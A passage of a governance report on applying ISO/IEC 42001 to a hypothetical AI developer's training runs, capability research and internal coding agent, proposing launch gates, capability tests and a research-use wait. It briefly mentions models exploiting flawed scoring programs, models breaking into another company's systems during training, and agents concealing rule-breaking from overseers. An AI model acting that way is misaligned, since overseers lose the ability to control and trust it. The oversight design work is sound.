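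A narrow scope also saves time and money. The German companies rated the time required at 4.16 as an obstacle, the cost at 3.55 and the difficulty of determining the scope at only 2.47. Mirtsch cites a survey of 25 certified Portuguese firms, most of which had spent more than 50,000 euros on implementation and certification. For a developer that trains large models, the researchers' lost time would matter more than such a sum. Most of the extra staff in the company-wide scope are in sales, legal, finance and personnel, and including them adds little. Wexcombe could get nearly all the benefit by extending the life-cycle scope to the 210 researchers and the coding agent.

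Secrecy matters more to a developer than to most companies. Auditors who examine capability research may see training methods that competitors would pay a lot to know, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The wording of the certificate is less of a problem, because it can refer to "capability research" without listing code names or revealing anything about individual projects.

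A developer could also apply the AIMS to research without having that part certified. This is common in information security. Of the 53 organisations in Mirtsch's survey that had adopted ISO/IEC 27001, 33 had no certificate. Leaving research uncertified would keep outside auditors away from the most sensitive work, but it would give customers no assurance about that work.

The best reason for a wide scope is that it makes the certification easier to describe honestly. People will shorten the certificate's wording to "Wexcombe is ISO/IEC 42001 certified". That is fair under the company-wide scope but misleading under the services scope, because most listeners will assume that the certificate covers how an AI company makes its AI. Even the company-wide scope would not justify calling the models safe, since the certification covers only a process, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic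 AI* (2026) also stresses.

The services scope is still defensible. The note to clause 3.1 allows partial scopes, and the ISO 14001 draft explicitly allows a management system to cover specific functions or sections of an organisation. Customers get assurance about the service they are buying. The company can learn on a part of the business where the procedures fit well, then extend the scope at a later audit. A smaller scope is also better if staff would take it seriously but ignore a larger one. Wexcombe would not deceive anyone if it wrote "certified for the operation of the Wexcombe Assistant" wherever it mentioned the certificate.

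This case is strongest for a company that buys its model from someone else. The security firm Coalfire says ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company carve out functions that "will not interact with" its management system. Wexcombe's training staff clearly don't meet that condition, because they make the model the whole service runs on. The services scope is a legitimate choice for Wexcombe, but it provides almost no evidence about how the company handles risk before release. For that, a reader would need at least the life-cycle scope with internal use and large research models added.

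### Signs of a badly drawn scope

A reader can spot some faults from the scope statement alone, but can find others only by comparing it with the company's organisation chart, risk register or website.

- The activities begin with deployment, although the company trains its own models.
- The company calls itself a provider and never a producer.
- The statement names a product without making clear whether it includes the model underneath.
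- The boundary follows departments while the work crosses them.
- A unit outside the scope supplies models to a unit inside it, and nobody has written down what information must come with them.
- The person named as top management cannot delay or stop the activities that create the largest risks to the certified service.
- The largest risks in the company's own risk register belong to activities outside the scope, and no document explains why. ISOQAR expects an ISO/IEC 27001 scope to state what the company has left out and the reason, which is a good habit even where the standard does not demand it.
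- The scope is older than the work. If Wexcombe gave 1,100 people a new coding agent in March and last reviewed its scope the previous summer, the review never considered the agent.
- The website says "certified company" and the certificate says "assistant".

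## Applying the controls to a large training run

Suppose Wexcombe has chosen the life-cycle scope and is about to train the next model in its family. It plans ninety days of pretraining and then two months of reinforcement learning with software tools, about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in all. Because this work is in scope, every clause of ISO/IEC 42001 and every Annex A control included in Wexcombe's statement of applicability (SoA) applies to it. Most of these controls require Wexcombe to document some aspect of the work, but none explicitly requires anyone to approve the run before it starts.

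The controls also leave a lot to the developer. The University of Edinburgh's lecture *Implementation of 42001* points out that the life cycle controls place requirements on the process "but leave many details undefined". Annex A uses "shall" for its controls, while the guidance in Annex B mostly uses "should". Under clause 6.1.3, Wexcombe has to consider that guidance but may implement a control in another way.

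### Before the run starts

Wexcombe must first assess the risks. Clause 6.1.2 requires it to identify them, analyse their consequences and (where applicable) their likelihood, compare the results with its own risk criteria, and decide which risks to treat first. These are risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", so the choice of objectives affects what the assessment finds. If Wexcombe's only objectives for the new model are a benchmark score and a release date, the theft of a checkpoint barely counts as a risk, because Wexcombe would still have its own copy and could release it on time. An objective such as "no unauthorised copy of a checkpoint leaves the training cluster" would bring theft into the assessment. Clause 6.2 also requires Wexcombe to monitor its objectives and, if practicable, make them measurable.

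Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", in the words of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. This is a good reason to rate a training run on the same scales as the previous model, so that a reader can see whether the risk has gone up. Likelihood is harder to rate, because nobody knows before training how well the model will be able to break into computers. Wexcombe can forecast this from smaller models, record the forecast as a range, and later compare it with the test results.

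Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 do not explicitly require Wexcombe to finish its risk and impact assessments before a large training run begins. They require both assessments at "planned intervals" or when someone proposes a significant change, and clause 8.2 also requires a new risk assessment when such a change occurs. A proposal to start a large run may well count as a significant change, but neither clause defines the term. Wexcombe can remove the doubt through its planned intervals, which do not have to be a number of months. It could plan to repeat both assessments before every large run and again after set amounts of computation, and an auditor could then check the dates.

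Under Clause 6.1.3, designated managers must also approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the risks that remain. This is the closest that the mandatory clauses come to a launch decision, but the approval has no set date, so one approval in January could cover every run that year.

Several Annex A controls also apply at this stage:

- *Requirements (A.6.2.2).* Wexcombe must specify and document requirements for a new AI system or a significant enhancement. ISMS.online's *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.6*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, lists intended purpose, law, data quality and security among the factors to consider. Since the intended use is still a forecast, Wexcombe should add requirements for the run itself, such as which networks the training environments may reach.
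- *Data (A.7).* Five controls cover the management of development data and its acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation. They do more before launch than most others, because the pretraining data has to exist by then. Wexcombe must document how it selects and filters the data, but it does not have to remove any particular kind of content, such as instructions for growing dangerous pathogens.
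- *Resources (A.4).* Wexcombe must document the data, tools, computing resources and people that the system needs. Under A.4.5, it would record what hardware it uses and where. A run ten times as large would need different figures in that record, but A.4.5 does not require a more senior approval.

The data controls fit reinforcement learning less well, because the run itself generates much of the training data. If the scoring program has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. Wexcombe would be wise to treat the tasks and scoring programs as part of its training data, record where they came from, and check their quality before using them.

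### While the model is training

A.6.2.3 requires records of the system's design and development. According to ISMS.online, these should describe the model's architecture, its data, and the measures against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The control does not specify how often Wexcombe has to update them. During ninety days of pretraining, engineers will restart the run after hardware faults, change settings and perhaps replace part of the data. An account written in the final week could satisfy the control, but an auditor learns much more from a dated log that the engineers kept as they worked.

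Control A.6.2.8 covers event logs, which record what the system does. As the consultancy AvISO restates the control, the organisation decides in which phases of the life cycle to keep them, "but at the minimum when the AI system is in use". During pretraining, nobody is using the model in the ordinary sense. Reinforcement learning is less clear, because the model may already be running commands on a computer, but the standard generally treats "develop" and "use" as separate activities. Wexcombe could therefore decide to start logging when it deploys the model.

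ISMS.online interprets the control more broadly and expects logs at every stage where the system interacts with data or makes decisions. This would be good practice, but the control's wording does not require it. An auditor can insist that Wexcombe has decided which phases to log. If the risk assessment lists harmful actions by the model during reinforcement learning as a risk, the auditor can also ask how Wexcombe would notice them without logs.

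Clause 8.1 applies throughout the run. It requires Wexcombe to set criteria for the processes it needs in order to meet the standard's requirements and treat its risks, and to control those processes against the criteria. Wexcombe must also keep enough records to give confidence that it carried out the processes as planned. If the run plan includes a condition for pausing, Wexcombe must follow it, but the clause does not require the plan to include one.

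### After training and at deployment

A.6.2.4 requires Wexcombe to define how it will verify and validate the system. The guidance, as ISMS.online describes it, covers test methods, release criteria, acceptable error rates, and test data that represent the intended domain of use. The guidance on test data suits a loan-scoring system better than a general-purpose model. Wexcombe intends customers to use the new model for office work, so a test team that followed the guidance narrowly would not check whether the model can find and exploit flaws in other companies' software. A.6.2.4 permits such a check at any point in the run but does not require it.

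The clearest gate in Annex A is in A.6.2.5, under which the organisation must document a deployment plan and make sure that appropriate requirements are met before deployment. AvISO restates the guidance as a set of "release criteria", which can include tests to pass, performance targets, user testing and sign-offs from management. That is close to what a careful developer would want before a launch. But the gate comes after Wexcombe has trained the model, which is too late for harm that occurs during the run. (Since giving a model to staff is also deployment, the gate does apply before internal use.)

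A.6.2.6 takes effect later still, because it covers the monitoring of a system in operation, along with repairs, updates and support. So of the seven controls from A.6.2.2 to A.6.2.8, the ones on deployment and operation do not affect a training run, and the one on event logs need not. The controls on requirements, development records and verification apply before deployment, as does some of the technical documentation under A.6.2.7.

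### Missing measures

Five measures that matter for a large run do not appear as controls in Annex A.

| Measure | Nearest wording | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Decision before launch | Development processes (A.6.1.3); acceptance of remaining risks (clause 6.1.3) | Neither has to precede a particular run |
| Capability tests at set points in the run | Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | The developer chooses the tests and their timing |
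| Criteria for stopping | Criteria for processes (clause 8.1) | None of the criteria has to end or pause a run |
| Protection of checkpoints | Development records (A.6.2.3) | A record of threats is not a safeguard |
| Isolation of reinforcement learning environments | Tools and computing resources (A.4.4, A.4.5) | The developer documents the equipment but need not restrict its connections |

A.6.1.3, on processes for responsible design and development, comes closest to requiring approval before a training run starts. Its guidance suggests that an organisation consider testing, human oversight, the timing of impact assessments, and the approvals it needs at various stages. Wexcombe could make the start of pretraining one of those stages, but it could equally require approval only for the design and the release.

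NIST, the US standards institute, matched its own AI risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the results point to the same gap. One item in the framework is determining whether an AI system's "development or deployment should proceed". NIST matched this item to the control on development processes, the one on verification and validation, and three controls on use. All five are relevant to that decision, but none is a control for making it. For security and resilience, NIST listed seven controls, including those on development records and on alignment with the organisation's other policies. None is specifically about preventing the theft of a model's parameters.

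A description of the equipment is also not enough to establish isolation. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and OpenAI detected this only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

### The European Commission's starting point

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the training run much more directly. They interpret the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the usual unit for measuring training. Training Wexcombe's new model would take five times as many.

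According to the guidelines, the life cycle of a general-purpose model begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". A footnote describes this as the foundational run on a large amount of data, which may follow smaller experimental runs. Whatever the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same life cycle, and the stages of development do not count as separate models. This approach avoids most of the arguments that ISO's vocabulary allows about whether a checkpoint is an AI system or whether further training begins a new life cycle.

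The starting point also determines when duties apply. A provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the life cycle, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and "before key decisions". It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, where appropriate over the whole life cycle. Wexcombe should estimate the computation before pretraining starts and, because the estimate is above the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate had been below it, Wexcombe would have had to keep tracking the total in case it crossed the threshold later.

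ISO's life cycle starts at inception, earlier than the Commission's, so a planning meeting six months before the run falls only within ISO's. But the Commission attaches continuous duties to the run, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets the developer choose most of the timing.

The Commission's rule has gaps too. "Key decisions" is undefined, and the decision to launch a training run comes just before the life cycle begins, so a provider could argue that the heading does not cover it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The guidelines clearly extend the duties back to pretraining for a model that Wexcombe later sells, but the duties might not apply to a large research model that it never sells.

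The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They do not appear to have been replaced, since the Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), carries the original date of 18 July 2025. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

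### How a developer adds its own controls

ISO/IEC 42001 lets Wexcombe fill the gaps itself. Clause 6.1.3 sets out the procedure:

1. Choose how to treat each risk from the risk assessment.
2. Determine all the controls that this treatment needs.
3. Compare them with Annex A to check that no necessary control is missing.
4. Identify any further controls that the treatment needs beyond those in Annex A.
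5. Record the result in the SoA.

A note to the clause says the organisation can design the additional controls or take them from existing sources. To protect checkpoints, Wexcombe could use access controls it already operates under ISO/IEC 27001. Once it determines that a development-related control is necessary, clause 8.1 requires it to implement the control and monitor whether it works, so an auditor can find Wexcombe in breach of a rule it wrote for itself.

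The weak point is in steps 3 and 4. The comparison with Annex A can reveal a data control that Wexcombe forgot, but not a missing launch gate, because Annex A doesn't list one. Wexcombe has to identify the need for a gate in its own risk assessment. An auditor can't demand one just because it is a good idea. But if Wexcombe has rated the theft of parameters as an unacceptable risk and its SoA contains nothing that would prevent it, the auditor can ask how Wexcombe is treating that risk.

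Certification can also give developers an incentive to write vague controls. If Wexcombe adopts a strict gate and one team ignores it, the auditor can record a nonconformity, whereas a rival without a gate has no such rule to break. A developer that mainly wants an easy audit will prefer a control such as "The team monitors capabilities during training as appropriate", which is almost impossible to fail.

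### Two controls that an auditor could test

A testable control names who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't. To decide who, Wexcombe could borrow from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Wexcombe might give oversight to a committee of its board, ownership to the research director, support and monitoring to a chief risk officer, and assurance to the internal auditors.

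The first control covers the launch:

> **W.1 Launch of large training runs.** This control applies to any model that Wexcombe expects to train with more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Nobody may start pretraining or reinforcement learning on such a model until the research director and the chief risk officer have both signed a launch record for that stage. The record must contain the compute estimate, a risk assessment and an impact assessment from the previous 30 days, and a pass or fail for each launch criterion in the run plan. The criteria must include an attempt by people outside the training team to copy a checkpoint without permission and, before reinforcement learning, an attempt to reach the internet from inside a training environment. Training may not start if either attempt succeeds or any other criterion fails. Only the board's risk committee may change a criterion, and it must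 record its reasons. The software that allocates chips must reject any job for such a model unless the job has a valid record number.

To test W.1, the auditor should start from the log of the software that allocates chips, because Wexcombe's file of launch records would omit any run that nobody recorded. The auditor lists every job above the limit in the past year, finds its record, and compares the time of the signatures with the time the job started. For one of the runs, the auditor traces each "pass" back to the evidence. An engineer can also try to submit a large job without a record number while the auditor watches.

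The second control applies once training has begun:

> **W.2 Capability tests during training.** In every stage under W.1, the test team must test a checkpoint after each tenth of the stage's planned computation. The run plan must list the tests and set a numerical limit for each before launch. If a result reaches its limit, or the test team has not reported within 72 hours, the training lead must pause the run within four hours. Training may resume only with a new launch record. The training lead must carry out one practice pause in every stage.

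The auditor can use the same log to work out when each test was due, compare those dates with the test reports, and have the team repeat one test on a stored checkpoint. The practice pause gives the auditor evidence that someone can stop the run, even in a year when no result reaches a limit.

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining often follows instructions badly, so a test can make it look less capable than it is. The test team would need to give each checkpoint some brief extra training first, which takes chips and staff away from the main run. It would therefore make sense to apply W.2 only to the largest runs.

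An auditor can find both controls in order and still know little about whether the limits are right. Wexcombe could set the limit for computer intrusion so high that no model would reach it. Judging whether a limit is too high takes expertise in the risk, but an expert can at least challenge a specific limit when it is written down.

### A real launch decision

In late 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a decision of the kind that W.1 would govern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage, reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives two main reasons: to improve the security of the model's weights (its parameters) and its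 alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

This has the basic form of a launch gate. The company compared its safeguards with a standard, found them insufficient, and did not start the run. The decision also shows that a developer in close competition can hold back a large run before anything has gone wrong. That is the best answer to the objection that no commercial developer would accept such a control.

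The announcement does not include the standard itself, who made the decision, or what evidence would allow the run to start in January. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", suggesting that perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The announcement does not settle this question. An auditor could largely settle it with a dated run plan showing the original start date and a launch record showing which criteria had failed.

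Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just ad hoc decisions. A control like W.1 could make one developer's decisions more predictable and let an auditor verify them, but it could not do this across the industry because each developer writes its own controls.

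Amodei's essay also proposes legislation that would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally. This would set a fixed date for the assessment, which clause 8.2 does not do.

How much a delayed launch achieves depends on its purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's delay on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median postponement of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's research continues while the run waits. Anthropic's other experiment is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. The group estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about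 two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects.

These are outputs of a forecasting model, from a group that wants a much longer pause, and they measure only the timing of capabilities, not whether six weeks of security work makes theft less likely. Reducing the risk of theft was one of the main reasons for the delay, and a launch gate can be worth having for that purpose even if it barely slows progress. W.1 would be the wrong tool for controlling how quickly Wexcombe's models become more capable, because Wexcombe's 210 capability researchers could carry on as before while the large run was on hold for a signature.

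## Applying the controls to capability research

Wexcombe's 210 capability researchers rarely work towards a launch. Suppose that in May they run 1,200 experiments in 60 projects. Most last a few hours, after which someone deletes the model. The life-cycle scope excludes this work, so suppose also that Wexcombe has since adopted the company-wide scope.

The standard's requirements now apply to capability research, but many of them fit it badly. Clause 6.1.1 ties risk to intended use, and a model trained to compare two learning schedules has no use beyond the comparison. Whether such a model counts as an AI system is debatable. The text published by iTeh Standards defines effectiveness partly as the extent to which "planned results are achieved", but researchers run experiments because they don't know the results in advance.

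However, failed experiments are not a problem in an audit, because a nonconformity is the non-fulfilment of a requirement and no clause requires a hypothesis to be true. Wexcombe can also plan results for the research process instead of the findings, such as having researchers register or delete every model within 30 days.

### Controls that suit research

Control A.6.1.2 requires the organisation to document objectives for responsible development and to build measures for achieving them into the development life cycle. In AvISO's restatement of the guidance, an organisation whose objective is fairness, for example, should reflect it in the requirements, data, training and testing. Fairness matters little for a model that nobody will use, but a note to clause 3.6 allows objectives to be specific to a process, so Wexcombe can set objectives for research as a whole.

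One such objective might be that no experiment contacts an outside system without approval. Wexcombe would then write a list of permitted connections into the requirements, use saved copies of websites as data, block all unlisted connections during training, and have someone try to get around the block. These measures work even if nobody knows what the experiment will find.

A.6.1.3 covers processes for responsible design and development. It suits research fairly well because Wexcombe can define a process once and use it for hundreds of experiments. The process can set out which experiments need approval, who gives it, and what happens after a surprising result.

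Surprising results also make A.3.3 important. According to AvISO, it requires the organisation to have a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system "throughout its life cycle". That life cycle starts at inception, so a researcher should be able to object to an experiment that is still being planned. ISMS.online's *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.3* paraphrases the guidance, which covers confidentiality and anonymity, access for contractors as well as employees, qualified staff to handle reports, and a timely response. At Wexcombe, the first person to notice a problem may be a junior researcher whose manager approved the experiment, so reports should go to someone outside the research unit. A.3.3 does not require the organisation to stop an experiment while it investigates a concern.

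Note 2 to clause 6.1.1 reduces repetition by letting an organisation consider AI systems in groups. The note does not mention impact assessments, so an auditor could question a single assessment that covers 300 models. Wexcombe's best answer would be that the models have the same design, data and isolation, and therefore the same possible consequences. It could not give that answer if one model in the group had access to the live internet.

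### One month's experiments in three tiers

Wexcombe could use these provisions to sort its projects into tiers by computation, model capability and access to other systems. A project goes into the highest tier it reaches on any of the three.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for the whole project | Up to 10²³ operations | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | More than 10²⁴ |
| Most capable model involved | Clearly weaker than the model on sale | About as capable as the model on sale | More capable than the model on sale |
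| Access to other systems | None | Listed systems inside Wexcombe | Any system outside Wexcombe |
| Record | Research question, compute limit and models used; one risk and impact assessment shared by similar projects | Also a forecast of the result, the project's own risk and impact assessments, test results, and where the parameters are stored | Also conditions for stopping, a full log of the model's actions, and a report within two weeks of the end |
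| Approval | Team leader, once per project | Head of the research group and a member of the test team | Research director and chief risk officer |
| Projects in May | 46 (1,004 experiments) | 11 (101 experiments) | 3 (95 experiments) |

A typical tier 1 project trains 300 tiny models to compare learning schedules and uses 3 × 10²² operations in total. A tier 2 project tries a new reinforcement learning method on a medium-sized model and uses 4 × 10²³ operations.

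The three projects in tier 3 are there for different reasons. One trains a research model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit for a W.1 launch record. Another uses a small, old model but lets it fill in forms on live websites. In the third, an agent running on an unreleased model designs and launches 90 tiny experiments by itself. If Wexcombe sorted by computation alone, the second and third projects would be in tier 1.

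The compute limit applies to the whole project so that nobody can avoid tier 2 by splitting one large experiment into fifty small ones. Capability is harder to judge because researchers must forecast it for any model they have not yet trained. These forecasts can be wrong, so Wexcombe needs a rule that if a model scores above its tier's limit, the team pauses the project and applies for approval in the higher tier. An auditor can compare the job logs and test scores with the project register to look for projects that should have moved up a tier but did not.

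A serious weakness of the tiers is that they cover what could go wrong during an experiment but not what Wexcombe learns from it. A project could reveal a training method that makes the next large model far more capable and still correctly stay in tier 1. Wexcombe should require teams to report any method they propose for a large run, so that the risk assessment for that run can cover it.

### The objection about paperwork

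Many researchers would say that these controls slow them down without making anyone safer. Gierl, who works for a certification firm, acknowledges that the standard requires "intensive documentation". Every clause from 4 to 10 calls for documents, while a researcher with a new idea wants to test it within hours. The paperwork may not improve safety either, because someone who is careless about isolation can also fill in a form carelessly.

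The time spent on paperwork depends heavily on the tiers. If a tier 1 project takes half an hour, a tier 2 project four hours and a tier 3 project thirty hours, May's 60 projects would need 157 hours, or about 45 minutes per researcher. Wexcombe would need 1,800 hours if it applied the tier 3 procedure to all of them. The introduction to the standard supports the lighter approach, since it recognises the need for a balance between "governance mechanisms and innovation".

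It is harder to show whether the procedure lowers risk. A record can lower risk only if it changes what someone does, for instance when a member of the test team finds an open network connection and refuses approval. Gierl advises building evidence that AI systems are "governed, not just documented". Wexcombe could count how often approvers refuse or change a project. If they approve all 60 projects every month without a question, the researchers are probably right about the forms, and Wexcombe should simplify or drop them. Evidence on ISO 14001 also supports the researchers' suspicion, since firms that put little effort into their systems performed no better than firms without the standard.

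Delay can also be useful. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capability work should slow down so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". A developer that wants to slow its research for that reason should do so openly rather than through tedious forms, which would delay harmless experiments as much as dangerous ones.

### Research exemptions in the EU's AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 has no exemption for research, but the EU's AI Act has two. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, including their output, if they are developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service.

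The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept both exemptions, and their wording is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

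Article 2(6) is the narrower exemption for a commercial developer, because a model trained partly for sale does not have research as its sole purpose. The Act also does not define scientific research, so it is unclear whether experiments meant to improve a company's next product qualify.

Article 2(8) exempts much more of Wexcombe's work, including the 300 tiny models. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the project that fills in forms on live websites may not qualify. Exempt activities must still comply with other applicable EU law, for example on personal data.

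The exemption in Article 2(8) also ends when someone puts the system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". If Wexcombe's staff in Dublin start using an agent to run experiments, Wexcombe has arguably put that agent into service, even though no customer can buy it. Article 2(6) might still exempt an agent built only for research, but not one that also fixes bugs in the company's products. Losing an exemption doesn't necessarily bring heavy duties, since many of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. For a general-purpose model that Wexcombe later sells, the European Commission's guidelines extend the provider's duties back to the start of pretraining.

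A developer might cite these exemptions as a reason to leave research out of its AIMS scope. It could argue that legislators considered the dangers of AI at length and decided not to regulate most research, so a voluntary standard need not go further. Using the same boundary for the law and the standard would also be simpler to manage. This argument is reasonable for a university group that trains small models on isolated machines.

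The case for exempting research is much weaker for Wexcombe. A law applies to every laboratory in its territory and carries penalties, so legislators have good reason to exempt small experiments as a class. Wexcombe, however, chooses its own procedures and can make them as light as those in its tier 1. The legal exemptions also depend largely on whether a system has reached the market or entered service, which has little bearing on whether someone could steal a research model or an agent could escape its test environment. Legal requirements are only one of the issues suggested for consideration in clause 4.1, so an exemption removes only one of the reasons for including research.

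To rely on the exemptions, Wexcombe would also need records of what its researchers were doing with an agent, so that it could show that the agent's sole purpose was research or that a test never reached real-world conditions. The tier 3 record would contain most of that information.

### When agents do the research

AI models already do part of this work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they produce most of the code at major AI companies. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI Builds Itself* warned that within two years AI systems could design, train and improve their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) recounts that Amodei's September essay described this process as already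 happening across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Research by agents is easier to bring under the standard than research by people. The agent that trains a throwaway model has an intended use, which is to design and run experiments for Wexcombe, while the model itself has hardly any. The agent is plainly an AI system "used by the organization", in the words of clause 4.1. The agent that launched the 90 tiny models in Wexcombe's third tier 3 project is therefore within the standard, even if Wexcombe could perhaps argue that the models are outside it.

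Agents make the approval process harder. An agent can propose 500 experiments overnight, and a team leader who approves them all within minutes has not reviewed them. It would be better to approve a budget in advance, with a compute limit, a list of permitted tools and an end date, and have the software that allocates chips enforce it. The agent must not be able to change those settings or approve its own project. Clause 3.1 defines an organisation as a person or group of people, which suggests that the responsibilities assigned under clause 5.3 belong to humans.

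The agent's own account is also weak evidence, because an agent that broke a rule might not report it. Wexcombe should record the agent's commands and network traffic in a log the agent cannot edit, and have a person check a sample of the agent's reports against that log. When engineers only use a model to help write code and then review the result, the ordinary rules for staff use are enough.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

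In his November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei calls this restriction an experiment and a "first small step" towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot yet do that but may be able to soon.

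The wait has a fixed length, so an auditor could check it by comparing the date training ended with the date of the first request in the access logs from a capability research team. This is much easier than judging whether a team used a model "responsibly".

The wording leaves several gaps, though. The 14 days start after training ends, so the commitment does not cover research that uses a checkpoint during training. Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities, and a tool that speeds up all experiments could be classified as capability research or not. Older models can still be used for the research during the 14 days. The passage also lists no tests that the new model must pass before the wait ends.

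Wexcombe could adopt a stricter version:

> **W.3 Waiting period for research use.** No capability research project may use a model trained under W.1, or any checkpoint of it, until 14 days after the model's training ends. During those 14 days, the test team must test how the model behaves when it runs experiments by itself and report the results to the chief risk officer. If the report is late or any result exceeds the limit in the run plan, the wait continues. The access software must block requests from research projects until the chief risk officer ends the wait in writing.

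W.3 applies to all models above a compute limit, so nobody has to decide whether a model advances the frontier. It still requires a judgement about what counts as capability research, but an auditor can check that judgement against the register of projects.

Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. Even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and nothing progresses during each wait, the total gain is 84 days. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei proposes an initial legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt this longer period unless its competitors do too.

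Häggström is right that a 14-day wait would do little to delay dangerous AI. The wait could still be worthwhile if the developer uses it to look for problems, since two weeks is enough to run many tests on a finished model before it is used to design its successor. Keeping a model that fails out of that work would require a rule that a failed test extends the wait, and the passage Häggström quotes contains no such rule.

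## Applying the controls to internal use of unreleased models

Control W.3 bars Wexcombe from using a new model in capability research for 14 days after its training run ends. It does not stop product engineers from using the model to write code immediately. Wexcombe might want to put the model into its coding agent straight away and offer the agent to 1,100 engineers and researchers, although no customer will get the model for three months. The capability researchers among them would have to wait 14 days. The company-wide scope covers this internal use.

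Wexcombe built the agent and its staff work with it, so Wexcombe is both the agent's producer and a user. As producer, it now has to apply control A.6.2.6, on monitoring and maintaining a system in operation. As user, it has to apply three controls that hardly matter during training. It must document its processes (A.9.2) and objectives (A.9.3) for using AI systems responsibly, and make sure that people use each system as intended (A.9.4). Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, calls the standard "light on detail", which is true of all four controls.

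Clause 4.1 of the standard covers AI systems the organisation uses, whoever built them. Gierl describes a user more narrowly, as someone who operates AI tools that someone else built. Wexcombe could use that description to argue that it is not a user of its own agent and try to exclude the A.9 controls from its statement of applicability (SoA), but the standard's text does not support this.

### Why a services scope misses the agent

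The services scope covers "deployment, monitoring and support" of the Wexcombe Assistant and the API. The coding agent is neither of these, so Wexcombe would not have to apply A.6.2.6 or the A.9 controls to it.

This is true even though about 500 of the 750 people inside that boundary use the agent. Some use it every day to repair the assistant. Control A.4.4 requires Wexcombe to document the tools it uses for an AI system, so the agent might be listed with other programming software. But the list need not include test results or limits on what the agent may do.

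The narrow boundary also affects roles. The 500 or so people inside it who use the agent fit Gierl's description of a user exactly, because colleagues outside the boundary built the agent. An auditor who expects the scope to reflect every role could ask why it leaves out the agent. Wexcombe could answer that clause 4.3 only required it to consider the matter.

### Giving engineers the coding agent

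Under the company-wide scope, Wexcombe has to apply the controls to the agent itself. The agent can read the company's code, propose changes to it and run programs on the company's computers.

| Step | What the controls require | What Wexcombe decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A deployment plan, with requirements met before deployment (A.6.2.5); a documented process for responsible use (A.9.2) | Which tests the model must pass and who signs |
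| Intended use | Use that matches the intended use (A.9.4) | How narrowly to describe that use |
| Permissions | A record of tools and computing resources (A.4.4, A.4.5) | Which files, machines and networks the agent can reach |
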